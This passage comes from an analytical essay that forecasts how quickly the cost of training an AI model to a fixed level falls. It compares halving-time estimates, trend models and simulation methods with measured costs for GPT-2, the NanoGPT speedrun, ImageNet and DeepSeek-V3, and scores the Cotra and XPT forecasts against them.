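| Algorithmic halving time | Yearly factor | Combined halving time | Tenfold fall | Hundredfold fall | Thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 months | 16x | 2.7 months | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 5.3 months | 4.8x | 4.4 months | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 8.4 months | 2.7x | 6.3 months | 1.7 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
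| 13 months | 1.9x | 8.6 months | 2.4 | 4.7 | 7.1 |
| 17.7 months | 1.6x | 10.4 months | 2.9 | 5.8 | 8.6 |

The three middle rows use the central estimate and 95% interval that Scharre took from the unpublished study of language models. The first row uses MIRI's median rate of catch-up progress, and the last uses a rate close to what Patel and Han measured in small experiments. If the halving time is 13 months instead of 8.4, a tenfold fall takes about eight months longer and a thousandfold fall about 23 months longer. The hardware doubling time matters much less. Across its 95% interval of 1.6 to 2.9 years, the thousandfold fall takes between 4.9 and 5.6 years.

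The interval from 5.3 to 13 months also depends on the choice of equation. When Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues pooled their ten best-performing equations, the median halving time was 7.8 months, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. With those values, a thousandfold fall could take from 1.2 to 8.6 years.

The cost on a given date is even less certain than the date on which training reaches a given cost. After five years, training to GPT-4's level would cost $3,800 at the 5.3-month rate and $390,000 at the 13-month rate. These costs differ by a factor of a hundred, while the times to reach $50,000 differ by a factor of only two. Scharre's projections of spending on the largest training runs show the same contrast. His three cases put spending in 2030 at between $7 billion and $450 billion, but in all of them it reaches $20 billion between 2027 and 2032.

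### Why the late side is longer

The waiting time is the number of cost halvings needed divided by the number of halvings per year. Suppose a forecast needs ten halvings and the cost halves between 1.5 and 2.5 times a year, with a central estimate of 2. The wait is 5 years at the central rate, 4 years at the fastest rate and 6.7 years at the slowest. Lowering the rate therefore moves the date more than raising it by the same amount. As the rate approaches zero, the wait grows without limit.

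The effect looks weaker in the table, where the interval runs from 1.6 years before the central date to 1.9 years after it. This is because the interval for the algorithmic rate is itself lopsided, extending 0.84 halvings a year above the central estimate of 1.43 but only 0.51 below it.

Because the range of dates stretches far on the late side, a few very slow cases can dominate the average date, so a median with percentiles is more informative. Drawing random values for the rate of progress is also safer than drawing them for the halving time, as a footnote in Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' paper illustrates. Fitting their equation only to non-transformer models gave a halving time of 8.8 months, with an interval from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time means that methods are getting worse. The interval includes a halving time of zero, which would mean infinitely fast progress,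 but excludes an infinite halving time, which would mean no progress and corresponds to a rate of zero.

### When both trends are fast or slow together

It is unlikely that both rates lie at the slow end of their intervals if their errors are independent. Let a be the distance from the central algorithmic rate to one end of its interval, and h the same distance for hardware. The distance for the combined rate is then:

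√(a² + h² + 2ρah)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two errors, from −1 to 1. Scharre combines his intervals with the simpler formula √(a² + h²), which assumes that ρ is zero.

The range for the thousandfold fall is 3.6 to 7.2 years if the errors in the two trends are independent. It widens to 3.4 to 7.9 years if the trends are always fast or slow together, and narrows to 3.8 to 6.4 years if one is always fast when the other is slow. Correlation has only a modest effect because most of the uncertainty comes from the algorithmic trend. If both trends were equally uncertain, perfect correlation would make the interval for the rate 41% wider than independence would.

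The correlation could be positive if AI investment falls, or negative if slower progress in chips leads to extra work on algorithms. Measurement can also make it negative. If a forecaster calculates the algorithmic gain by dividing the total fall in cost by the hardware gain, overestimating the hardware gain makes the algorithmic gain too low by the same factor. The two errors cancel when the forecaster multiplies the gains back together.

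### The past rate and the future rate

Statistical intervals describe how well researchers know the average rate in their data. They don't include the chance that the rate will change. Scharre lists that chance as a separate uncertainty and uses scenarios to explore it. In one, chip improvement slows from 2027 and stops by 2035, which has about the same total effect as an abrupt stop in 2031.

The date in the GPT-4 forecast slips by 17 months if chips stop improving after one year, but by only about a month if they stop after five, because the cost has nearly reached the budget by then. A slowdown in algorithmic progress would be worse, and even perfect knowledge of past progress wouldn't rule it out. If the algorithmic halving time doubled to 16.8 months after two years, the thousandfold fall would take 7.2 years, about the same as if the rate had been at the slow end of its interval all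 along.

It is unclear whether the rate of algorithmic progress has been constant. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tested this by letting the rate change once, at the start of a year between 2016 and 2020. They estimated much faster progress after the change when they placed it in 2017, but usually only slightly faster progress when they placed it in another year. They don't consider this strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and they note that their method has too little statistical power to rule out smaller changes.

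### Costs as a random walk

Other technologies offer evidence on how often steady trends continue. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used the cost histories of products ranging from transistors and solar panels to chemicals and beer. They began with a general form of Moore's law, in which a technology's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year, and added random shocks:

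Log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + shock

In a random walk with drift, the natural logarithm of cost changes each year by an average amount, called the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so the forecaster projects from the current cost. The more common approach fits a straight line through the logarithms of past costs and treats each year's deviation as temporary. If a chip shortage pushes prices above that line, the forecaster expects them to return to it.

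Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from m yearly changes and looks t years ahead. The forecast error has two parts:

Error = t × (true drift − estimated drift) + the sum of the next t shocks

The first part comes from measuring the past rate badly, and the second from future events that nobody could have known about. If K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, the expected squared error is:

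K² × (t + t²/m)

For a five-year forecast based on ten yearly changes, the sum in brackets is 5 + 2.5, so future shocks account for two thirds of the squared error. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the record. If K must also be estimated from the same short record, the expected error is even larger.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date to years whose outcome is already known. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Each forecast used only the five most recent yearly changes. They made every possible forecast up to 20 years ahead, 6,391 in all.

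The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond attribute the difference to shocks that partly carry over into the next year. They represent this with a parameter θ, which changes the bracket to:

[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (t + t²/m)] ÷ (1 + θ²)

A θ of 0.63 fits the forecast errors well. For the five-year forecast above, it raises the bracket from 7.5 to 12.7. Farmer and Lafond chose this value because it matched the errors, so the good fit is partly a result of that choice, though the same value did match the errors at 20 different forecast lengths. Averaging the estimates from individual technologies gives a θ of only about 0.25, which is too low to account for all of the error.

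The test probably makes trend forecasts look somewhat more accurate than they are, because it included only technologies that had improved over the whole record. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones those would be. Nuclear electricity, for example, was excluded because it became more expensive. Even among the included technologies, progress more than 11 years ahead tended to be slower than forecast, though few records are long enough to test this.

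Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors shrank as they used longer records, up to the 16 years they tested in detail. This favours a long hardware series over the three years of data behind Epoch AI's newest estimate. Farmer and Lafond also found that costs that fall faster are more volatile. A straight line fits this relationship well, with volatility, K, equal to about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly fall in log cost. A curve fitted to the logarithms gives lower values of K for technologies whose costs fall very fast.

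Nobody has a ten-year record of what it costs to train a model to GPT-4's level, so a forecaster has to estimate K from these other technologies. Scharre's inputs imply that log cost falls by 1.32 a year, which gives a K of about 0.6 from the curve and 1.0 from the straight line. Both values are extrapolations, because even the fastest decline in the data, for DNA sequencing, was only 0.84 a year.

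With a K of 0.6, a θ of 0.63 and ten yearly changes, the chance that the cost has fallen to $50,000 is 10% after 3.6 years (early 2026), 50% after 5.2 years (autumn 2027) and 90% after 8.2 years (autumn 2030), counting from mid-2022. With a K of 1.0, the 10% and 90% points move to 2.9 and 12 years. The range extends much later than the published intervals for the two rates would imply, even though those are 95% intervals and this range covers only 80%.

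### If costs follow production instead of time

In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of an aeroplane depends on how many the industry has already built. In the general version, known as Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, Q:

Cost = a × Q^(−b)

Here a sets the starting cost and b sets how fast it falls. If b is 0.32, each doubling of Q makes the product about 20% cheaper.

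In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six proposed laws by hindcasting the costs of 62 technologies, and found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts. Farmer and Lafond describe the result as roughly a tie with Moore's law. They also object that Nagy and colleagues modelled shocks as temporary deviations from a line, which made short-term forecasts less accurate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two laws' errors and found that they usually had the same sign and a similar size, so switching to the other law seldom helps when one fails.

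The results are close because production of most of these technologies grew roughly exponentially for long periods. If Q doubles every year, a fixed saving per doubling is also a fixed saving per year, so the two laws give the same forecast. Their forecasts differ only when the growth rate of production changes.

A slowdown in AI investment would be such a change. Suppose that cumulative spending on AI is a proxy for cumulative production and has doubled every year, so total spending to date is twice last year's. At Scharre's rates, training cost has halved 1.9 times for each doubling, so a thousandfold fall in cost requires cumulative spending to grow about 38-fold. The table shows how long that takes if yearly spending grows more slowly from now on.

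| Rule for falling costs | Spending keeps doubling | Spending grows 30% a year | Spending stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law for chips and algorithms | 5.2 years | 5.2 years | 5.2 years |
| Wright's law for chips and algorithms | 5.2 years | 11 years | 73 years |

The yearly doubling is invented, and 73 years is far beyond what the tests can support. But the table shows how much a forecast can depend on an assumption that we can barely test against past data. If chips follow Wright's law but algorithms keep improving with time regardless of spending, flat spending delays the date by only about 13 months, to 6.3 years. So the important uncertainty is whether algorithmic progress depends on spending.

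Wright's law may not hold so strictly for AI. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright studied better manufacturing of a fixed design, such as workers becoming faster with practice. AI costs fall largely because of new chips and new methods. Cause and effect can also run the other way, since a cheaper product sells more. But a forecast based only on the calendar assumes that progress would continue at the same pace if companies stopped paying for it, which is hard to believe for either trend. A forecaster who expects a slowdown should calculate the date with both rules.

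### Simulating the date

A spreadsheet or short program can combine these uncertainties:

1. Fix the target and the budget. Draw a starting cost from its interval and calculate how many halvings the forecast needs.
2. Draw a yearly rate for hardware and one for algorithms, both in halvings per year. For algorithms, choose a study at random first and then a value from its interval, because the studies disagree by more than most of their intervals suggest. Draw the two rates with a positive correlation if the same events are likely to affect both.
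3. For each simulated year, add the two rates and a random shock. A K of 0.6 in natural logarithms is about 0.87 halvings. Let part of each shock carry over into the next year.
4. Give each trend some chance of slowing or stopping in any year. This number has to come from judgement, so run the simulation with several values.
5. Record when the total first reaches the required number of halvings. If that hasn't happened after, say, 30 years, record that the cost never reached the budget.
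6. Repeat this 10,000 times. Report the median date, the 10th and 90th percentiles, and the share of runs that never reached the budget.

The choice of studies in the second step will probably affect the result more than any other setting. Giving more weight to MIRI's rates puts many dates within two or three years, while giving more weight to small retraining experiments puts many of them more than eight years away.

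The simulation still can't correct a rate measured on a different target or a different size of run. If the rates come from reasoning tests but the target is factual knowledge, or if they come from frontier runs but the budget is tiny, all 10,000 dates will probably be too early and the range will look just as precise. It is better to simulate each target and budget separately than to widen one range to cover them all.

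A major new method is also hard to account for. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate the transformer's gain at 7.2x, and another invention of that size would make the date about 18 months earlier. But their average rate already includes the transformer, so adding a full extra jump assumes that such inventions will become more frequent. Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors reflect several abrupt changes of trend in other technologies, so the random shocks allow for some surprises of this kind. Whether they allow for enough depends on whether AI training is as predictable as those technologies.

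## Forecasts compared with what training has actually cost

Testing a combined forecast requires a model that someone trained again years later, and the cost of both runs. GPT-2 has the longest such record. OpenAI released it in February 2019, and Andrej Karpathy has since used rented chips to train a model that matches it and published the cost.

### GPT-2, from $43,000 to $73

Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, calculates that GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000 to train, based on 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each.

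In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy calls these processors chips, but Google's price of $8 an hour was for a device with four chips. Morales, in *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*, gives a reported price of $256 an hour, which matches 32 whole devices. If OpenAI had used only 32 chips, the run would have cost about $10,800, and the later fall in cost would be four times smaller. The length of the run is less certain. Karpathy's sources for it are a 2019 Reddit thread and a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, while Morales says the number of hours is unknown.

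The 2024 run reproduced GPT-2 itself, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The 2026 runs use nanochat, Karpathy's short public training program, and only have to beat GPT-2's score on CORE, which combines 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. nanochat's *Leaderboard* gives the training times, and the 2026 costs are based on a price of $24 an hour for eight H100s.

| Date | Hardware | Hours | Cost |
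|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 (release) | 32 TPU v3 devices | 168 | $43,000 |
| 2024 | Eight H100s | 24 | $672 |
| January 2026 | Eight H100s | 3.04 | $73 |
| Early March 2026 | Eight H100s | 2.02 | $48 |
| 9 March 2026 | Eight H100s | 1.80 | $43 |

From 2019 to January 2026 the cost fell about 590-fold, to $73. That is a fall of 2.5x a year, or a halving time of about nine months. With Scharre's 6.3-month halving time, the cost would have fallen about 10,000-fold, to near $4, and would have reached $73 in late 2023, two years earlier than it did.

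Nearly all of the error comes from the algorithmic rate. The peak speed that a dollar rents rose 6.3-fold between the two runs, or 1.3x a year, close to Scharre's 1.39x. Everything else together improved 94-fold, or 1.9x a year, whereas Scharre assumed 2.7x. The next table starts from $43,000 and combines hardware growth of 1.3x a year with several published algorithmic rates.

| Source of the algorithmic rate | Yearly factor | Forecast cost in early 2026 | Forecast date for $73 |
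|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57x | $290 | Early 2028 |
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7x | $180 | Spring 2027 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2.5x | $11 | Mid-2024 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, first version | 2.7x | $7 | Early 2024 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, peer-reviewed version | 3.9x | $0.50 | Early 2023 |
| What happened | 1.9x | $73 | January 2026 |

Of these rates, only Hernandez and Brown's was available in 2020. A forecaster who used it then would have overestimated the cost by a factor of 2.5 and expected the $73 run about 15 months later than it happened. That is respectable accuracy for a seven-year forecast, but some of it is probably luck because the rate came from image classification.

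The language-model rates were too fast for GPT-2, probably because they include the growing gains from switching to the transformer, which GPT-2 already used. Forethought's rate for small runs, a doubling every 13 months, gives an accurate forecast of $78, but that rate comes almost entirely from the same switch, which can't explain the fall in GPT-2's training cost.

### What made GPT-2 cheaper

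Training cost fell because a dollar of rent buys more peak FLOP, utilisation is higher and training needs fewer FLOP. A TPU v3 device has a peak of about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so a dollar of rent bought 1.9 × 10¹⁷ peak FLOP in 2019. An H100 rented at $3 an hour provides 1.2 × 10¹⁸ peak FLOP per dollar.

The log on nanochat's leaderboard page lists 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the $73 run, which implies 50% utilisation. The 2019 figures are rougher, because OpenAI did not publish how many times GPT-2 went through its training text. A common estimate of ten passes implies about 100 billion tokens, 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP and 11% utilisation. The 2024 run needed about a third as many FLOP as that 2019 estimate.

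| Source of the fall | 2019 to 2024 | 2019 to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP per dollar | 5.4x | 6.3x |
| Fewer FLOP needed | 3x | 21x |
| Higher utilisation | 4x | 4.5x |
| Total | 64x | 590x |

Nvidia also advertises a speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for the H100, twice the figure behind this table. That speed requires half the numbers in each small block to be zero (sparsity), which isn't the case in ordinary training. Using it for the 2019–2024 fall would attribute nearly 11x to hardware instead of 5.4x and leave only 2x for utilisation. The total would still be right, so it wouldn't reveal the mistake, but a forecaster who projected the hardware factor forward would overstate the trend.

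The number of passes GPT-2 made through its training text has a similar effect. If it made 30 passes instead of ten, the FLOP needed fell 62-fold and utilisation rose only 1.5-fold. The product of the two stays at 94 because the training bill and hardware prices determine it.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* splits the same 600-fold fall differently: 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from software tuned to the chips and 8x from better data. These are guesses meant to show that the total is plausible. The factors for algorithms and data multiply to 40x, compared with the 21x reduction in FLOP above, but the difference is well within the uncertainty about GPT-2's training.

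How much the training data helps depends on the test. GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while the $73 model was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection selected for its educational content, which should suit CORE's questions. In March 2026, a run whose main change was a switch to Nvidia's ClimbMix collection cut the training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02. Karpathy had already tried three other collections, and each made the results worse.

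CORE scores also vary by chance. Karpathy ran the ClimbMix recipe seven times with identical settings and got scores from 0.251 to 0.268. Three of the seven runs scored below GPT-2's 0.2565. The recipe beats GPT-2 on average, but someone trying to match GPT-2 may have to pay for more than one run.

Some of these gains can't continue. Utilisation rose from about 11% to 50%, which cut the cost by 1.24x a year, but it can at most double from here. Without that contribution, the cost would have fallen 2.0x a year instead of 2.5x. After seven more years, the $73 run would cost 12 cents at 2.5x a year, or about 57 cents at 2.0x.

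Shorter number formats may help less than their peak speeds suggest. An H100's peak speed is twice as high for 8-bit arithmetic as for 16-bit, but when Karpathy moved most of the model to 8 bits, the training time fell only from 3.04 hours to 2.91. Each training step was faster, but the model improved slightly less per step. He also changed the model's size in that run, so the effect of 8-bit arithmetic alone is unclear.

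### The first cheap run comes when somebody tries

The nine-month halving time is an average over two periods with different rates. The cost halved about every 11 months between 2019 and the reproduction in mid-2024, then about every six months until January 2026, which is slightly faster than Scharre's rate. Lower rental prices contributed little to the second fall, since the price of renting eight H100s dropped only from $28 to $24 an hour.

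One explanation is that few people had a reason to make GPT-2 cheap to train before 2024. Many of the methods already existed, but nobody had combined them for this purpose. The published cost is therefore an upper limit on the lowest cost possible at the time. Karpathy thought the 2.5x yearly fall was an underestimate, and within six weeks the record was down to $43. That made the total fall almost 1,000-fold, or about 2.65x a year.

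This partly accounts for the error in Scharre's rate, because a skilled person who tried in 2023 might have achieved a lower cost than the record suggests. I doubt that it accounts for the whole error. The forecast puts the cost at about $4 in January 2026, when people were competing to lower it, but even the March record was ten times higher.

The choice of prices, by contrast, makes the fall look larger, because the 2019 figure uses Google's on-demand price and the 2026 figure uses a cheap specialist provider's. At the $10.08 an hour that large clouds averaged in June 2026, the $73 run would have cost $245, and the fall since 2019 would be only 175-fold, or 2.1x a year. At the other extreme, two hours on spot capacity can cost about $15, according to nanochat's own guide.

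None of these prices includes the cost of working out how to train the model. In a 2024 forum thread on Karpathy's reproductions, one participant said that he had valued his own time at zero, and guessed that the talent behind the original GPT-2 cost at least ten times as much as the computation. furrypony2718, who started the thread, replied that the reproductions show what a technology eventually costs, rather than what it costs to develop.

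AI agents have begun to do some of this work. The improvements behind the 9 March record came from a system that tested changes on a smaller model without human direction. According to Latent Space, it made about 700 changes and found about 20 that also worked on the full model. Together, those 20 or so cut the training time by 11%. The $43 figure excludes the cost of computation for the trials.

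### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the public NanoGPT speedrun, every entrant uses eight H100s, and the main track is for the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. In April, METR (2026) analysed the 77 records that 36 contributors had submitted since May 2024. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold gain in under two years. At $24 an hour, the cost of a run fell from $18 to 57 cents. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) reports a price close to that initial $18 for a model of the same size, trained on older A100 chips.

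Spread over the seven years since GPT-2, the contest's 31-fold efficiency gain is about 1.6x a year, well below the 6.5x a year it implies at face value. The longer period is more appropriate because the contest began with a recipe close to that of 2019, and the early contributors mostly caught up with research that others had already published. METR traces a gain of 6.7x to ideas that contributors imported directly, 3.0x to ideas they adapted and only 1.6x to ideas they invented.

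METR also cites two analyses of progress since 2019, one by Parker Whitfill and one by Hans Gundlach. Both estimate that FLOP efficiency grew 1.6x to 1.7x a year, but they disagree on the total gain. Whitfill estimates that training became 707 times faster on fixed hardware, including gains from software that uses the chips better, while Gundlach estimates a 75-fold reduction in cost. Karpathy's record shows a 94-fold gain after removing hardware prices, which is much closer to Gundlach's figure. If the gain had matched Whitfill's figure, with the same hardware gain, the $73 run would have cost about $10.

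The 1.6x rate excludes gains from better training data because the contest fixes the text. Karpathy's 2024 reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 matched one of the original's test scores with about a tenth of the tokens the original probably used. If a tenfold gain from data applied on top of the 31x, the rate would rise to about 2.3x a year. This is generous, since some of the reduction in tokens came from not repeating the same text ten times, and a gain on one test may not hold on others.

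Progress was also uneven. The record had fallen below three minutes by May 2025, a gain of more than 15x in the first year, but it improved only about 2x over the next ten months. METR attributes about 21x of the 31x gain to shallow or moderate ideas, such as adopting a new software library that made one run 30% faster.

It isn't clear how well such gains transfer to bigger models. Muon, an optimiser invented for the speedrun, later helped train large models such as Kimi K2. But Karpathy found that some methods from the speedrun did not work in nanochat, and concluded that settings tuned on small models don't carry over reliably. METR warns that a 124-million-parameter model may behave very differently from one with over 100 billion.

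In July, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. A 1% saving on a 57-cent run is about half a cent, so the work would pay for itself only after more than 400,000 runs, whereas the same improvement would save $50,000 on a single $5 million run. Large developers therefore have a reason to keep looking for small gains, and people with small budgets mostly benefit when those gains become public.

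### ImageNet, GPT-3 and GPT-4

In the ImageNet example, the training cost fell at least 200-fold, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The halving time is 6.3 months, the same as in Scharre's forecast for GPT-4. Combining Scharre's hardware rate with Erdil and Besiroglu's nine-month algorithmic rate gives a 2021 cost of about $7. Using Hernandez and Brown's 16-month algorithmic rate instead gives $33, so the rate that worked best for GPT-2 was the wrong one for ImageNet, even though both targets were cheap and well known.

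ImageNet is an easier test of the method than GPT-2 because researchers competed on it throughout the period. The formula is also more likely to match the ImageNet costs because Erdil and Besiroglu estimated their rate from ImageNet results after most of the fall in training cost had happened.

For GPT-3, the available prices mainly test the hardware half of the forecast. In the 2024 post that Willison describes, Karpathy estimated that a 350-million-parameter version of GPT-3 would cost about $2,000 to train. The full model has 500 times as many parameters and was trained on the same 300 billion tokens. At the same price per FLOP, repeating its original recipe would have cost about $1 million, excluding any extra cost of connecting many servers. The example rate used for GPT-3 elsewhere gives $670,000. Neither figure includes the savings from a better recipe, so both should be well above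 the lowest cost of matching GPT-3 on a test.

The best-known training cost for a model at or above GPT-4's level comes from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek counted 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours in its December 2024 technical report for DeepSeek-V3 and priced them at $2 each, for a total of $5.576 million. It stated that this covers only the official training of V3, not the earlier research and experiments. If that earlier work took the same share of computation as at MiniMax or Z.ai, the total would have been $25 million to $45 million.

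Scharre projected that a GPT-4 equivalent would cost $4 million to train in 2024. DeepSeek-V3 cost somewhat more but beat the original GPT-4 on common tests, so its cost is an upper limit on the cost of matching GPT-4. The cost of that capability therefore fell from $50 million in mid-2022 to at most $5.6 million at the end of 2024, a decline of at least 2.4x a year. This is consistent with Scharre's rate of 3.7x a year but can't confirm it.

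Scharre's inputs give a training cost of about $250,000 for 2026, which buys 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP at the example rate. In MIRI's trend, the compute needed to match GPT-4's benchmark score falls 8.6x a year and had already reached about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or about $310,000, by July 2025. Scharre's rate gives about $950,000 for that summer, so by this measure the forecast had costs falling too slowly.

I give this result much less weight than the GPT-2 result. The $310,000 is calculated from a fitted line rather than an amount anyone paid, and the objections to that line, such as benchmark training and the uncounted cost of teacher models, still apply.

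### Scoring Cotra and the forecasting tournament

Forecasts of transformative AI offer another check because they list their hardware and algorithmic inputs separately. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) compares Ajeya Cotra's inputs with those of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The medians in the table come from the tournament's superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests. The last column uses later measurements, including the GPT-2 runs.

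| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecasters | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 | 5.9 × 10¹⁷ in the $73 run of 2026 |
| Halving time of computing prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7–2.6 years |
| Halving time of computation needed | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years | 0.2–1.6 years |
| Most expensive training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | $50 million in 2022 |
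| Doubling time of spending on that run | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 0.8 years before 2024 |

Before the tournament ended, OpenAI had already spent more on GPT-4's final training run in 2022 than the superforecasters expected for the most expensive run in 2024, though it had not yet released the model. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 is harder to score. Scharre's spending trend gives about $650 million for that year, which suggests her order of magnitude was right, but that figure is a projection, not a measured cost. In 2022 Cotra lowered her odds of a $1 billion run by 2025.

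Whether Cotra's or the tournament's forecast of FLOP per dollar was more accurate depends on how we measure it. In July 2023, Hadshar judged from Epoch AI's estimates that Cotra's figure would prove more accurate and that the tournament's was already too low. The tournament had asked about the cheapest peak speed at retail prices, and the best gaming card of 2023 had a theoretical peak of 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. But Karpathy's actual run got 5.9 × 10¹⁷, which is close to the tournament's figure and a sixth of Cotra's. Part of the gap from Cotra's figure comes from her assumption that large companies pay only a half to a third of the usual price.

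Both sets of forecasters mostly expected algorithms to improve more slowly than they have. The tournament's forecast of 1.6 years matches the slow end of the measured range, and all of Cotra's values are slower still. These comparisons are loose because the tournament's question covered ImageNet up to 2030, while Cotra was forecasting progress towards transformative AI between 2025 and 2100 and spent very little time on this input.

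With that caution, the same rates can be applied to GPT-2. Halving times of 2.5 years for both trends, within Cotra's range, give a training cost of about $890 in early 2026. The tournament's rates give about $630, and Scharre's give $4. The actual cost was $73, so the first two forecasts were about ten times too high and the third was about 17 times too low.

In Cotra's model, her own inputs gave a 46% chance that the computation needed for transformative AI would be affordable by 2050, and the superforecasters' medians gave about 20%. The largest cause of the difference was growth in spending, which is irrelevant to a forecast for a small, fixed budget. The superforecasters also didn't seem to believe the model. With their inputs it gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when the organisers asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75%.
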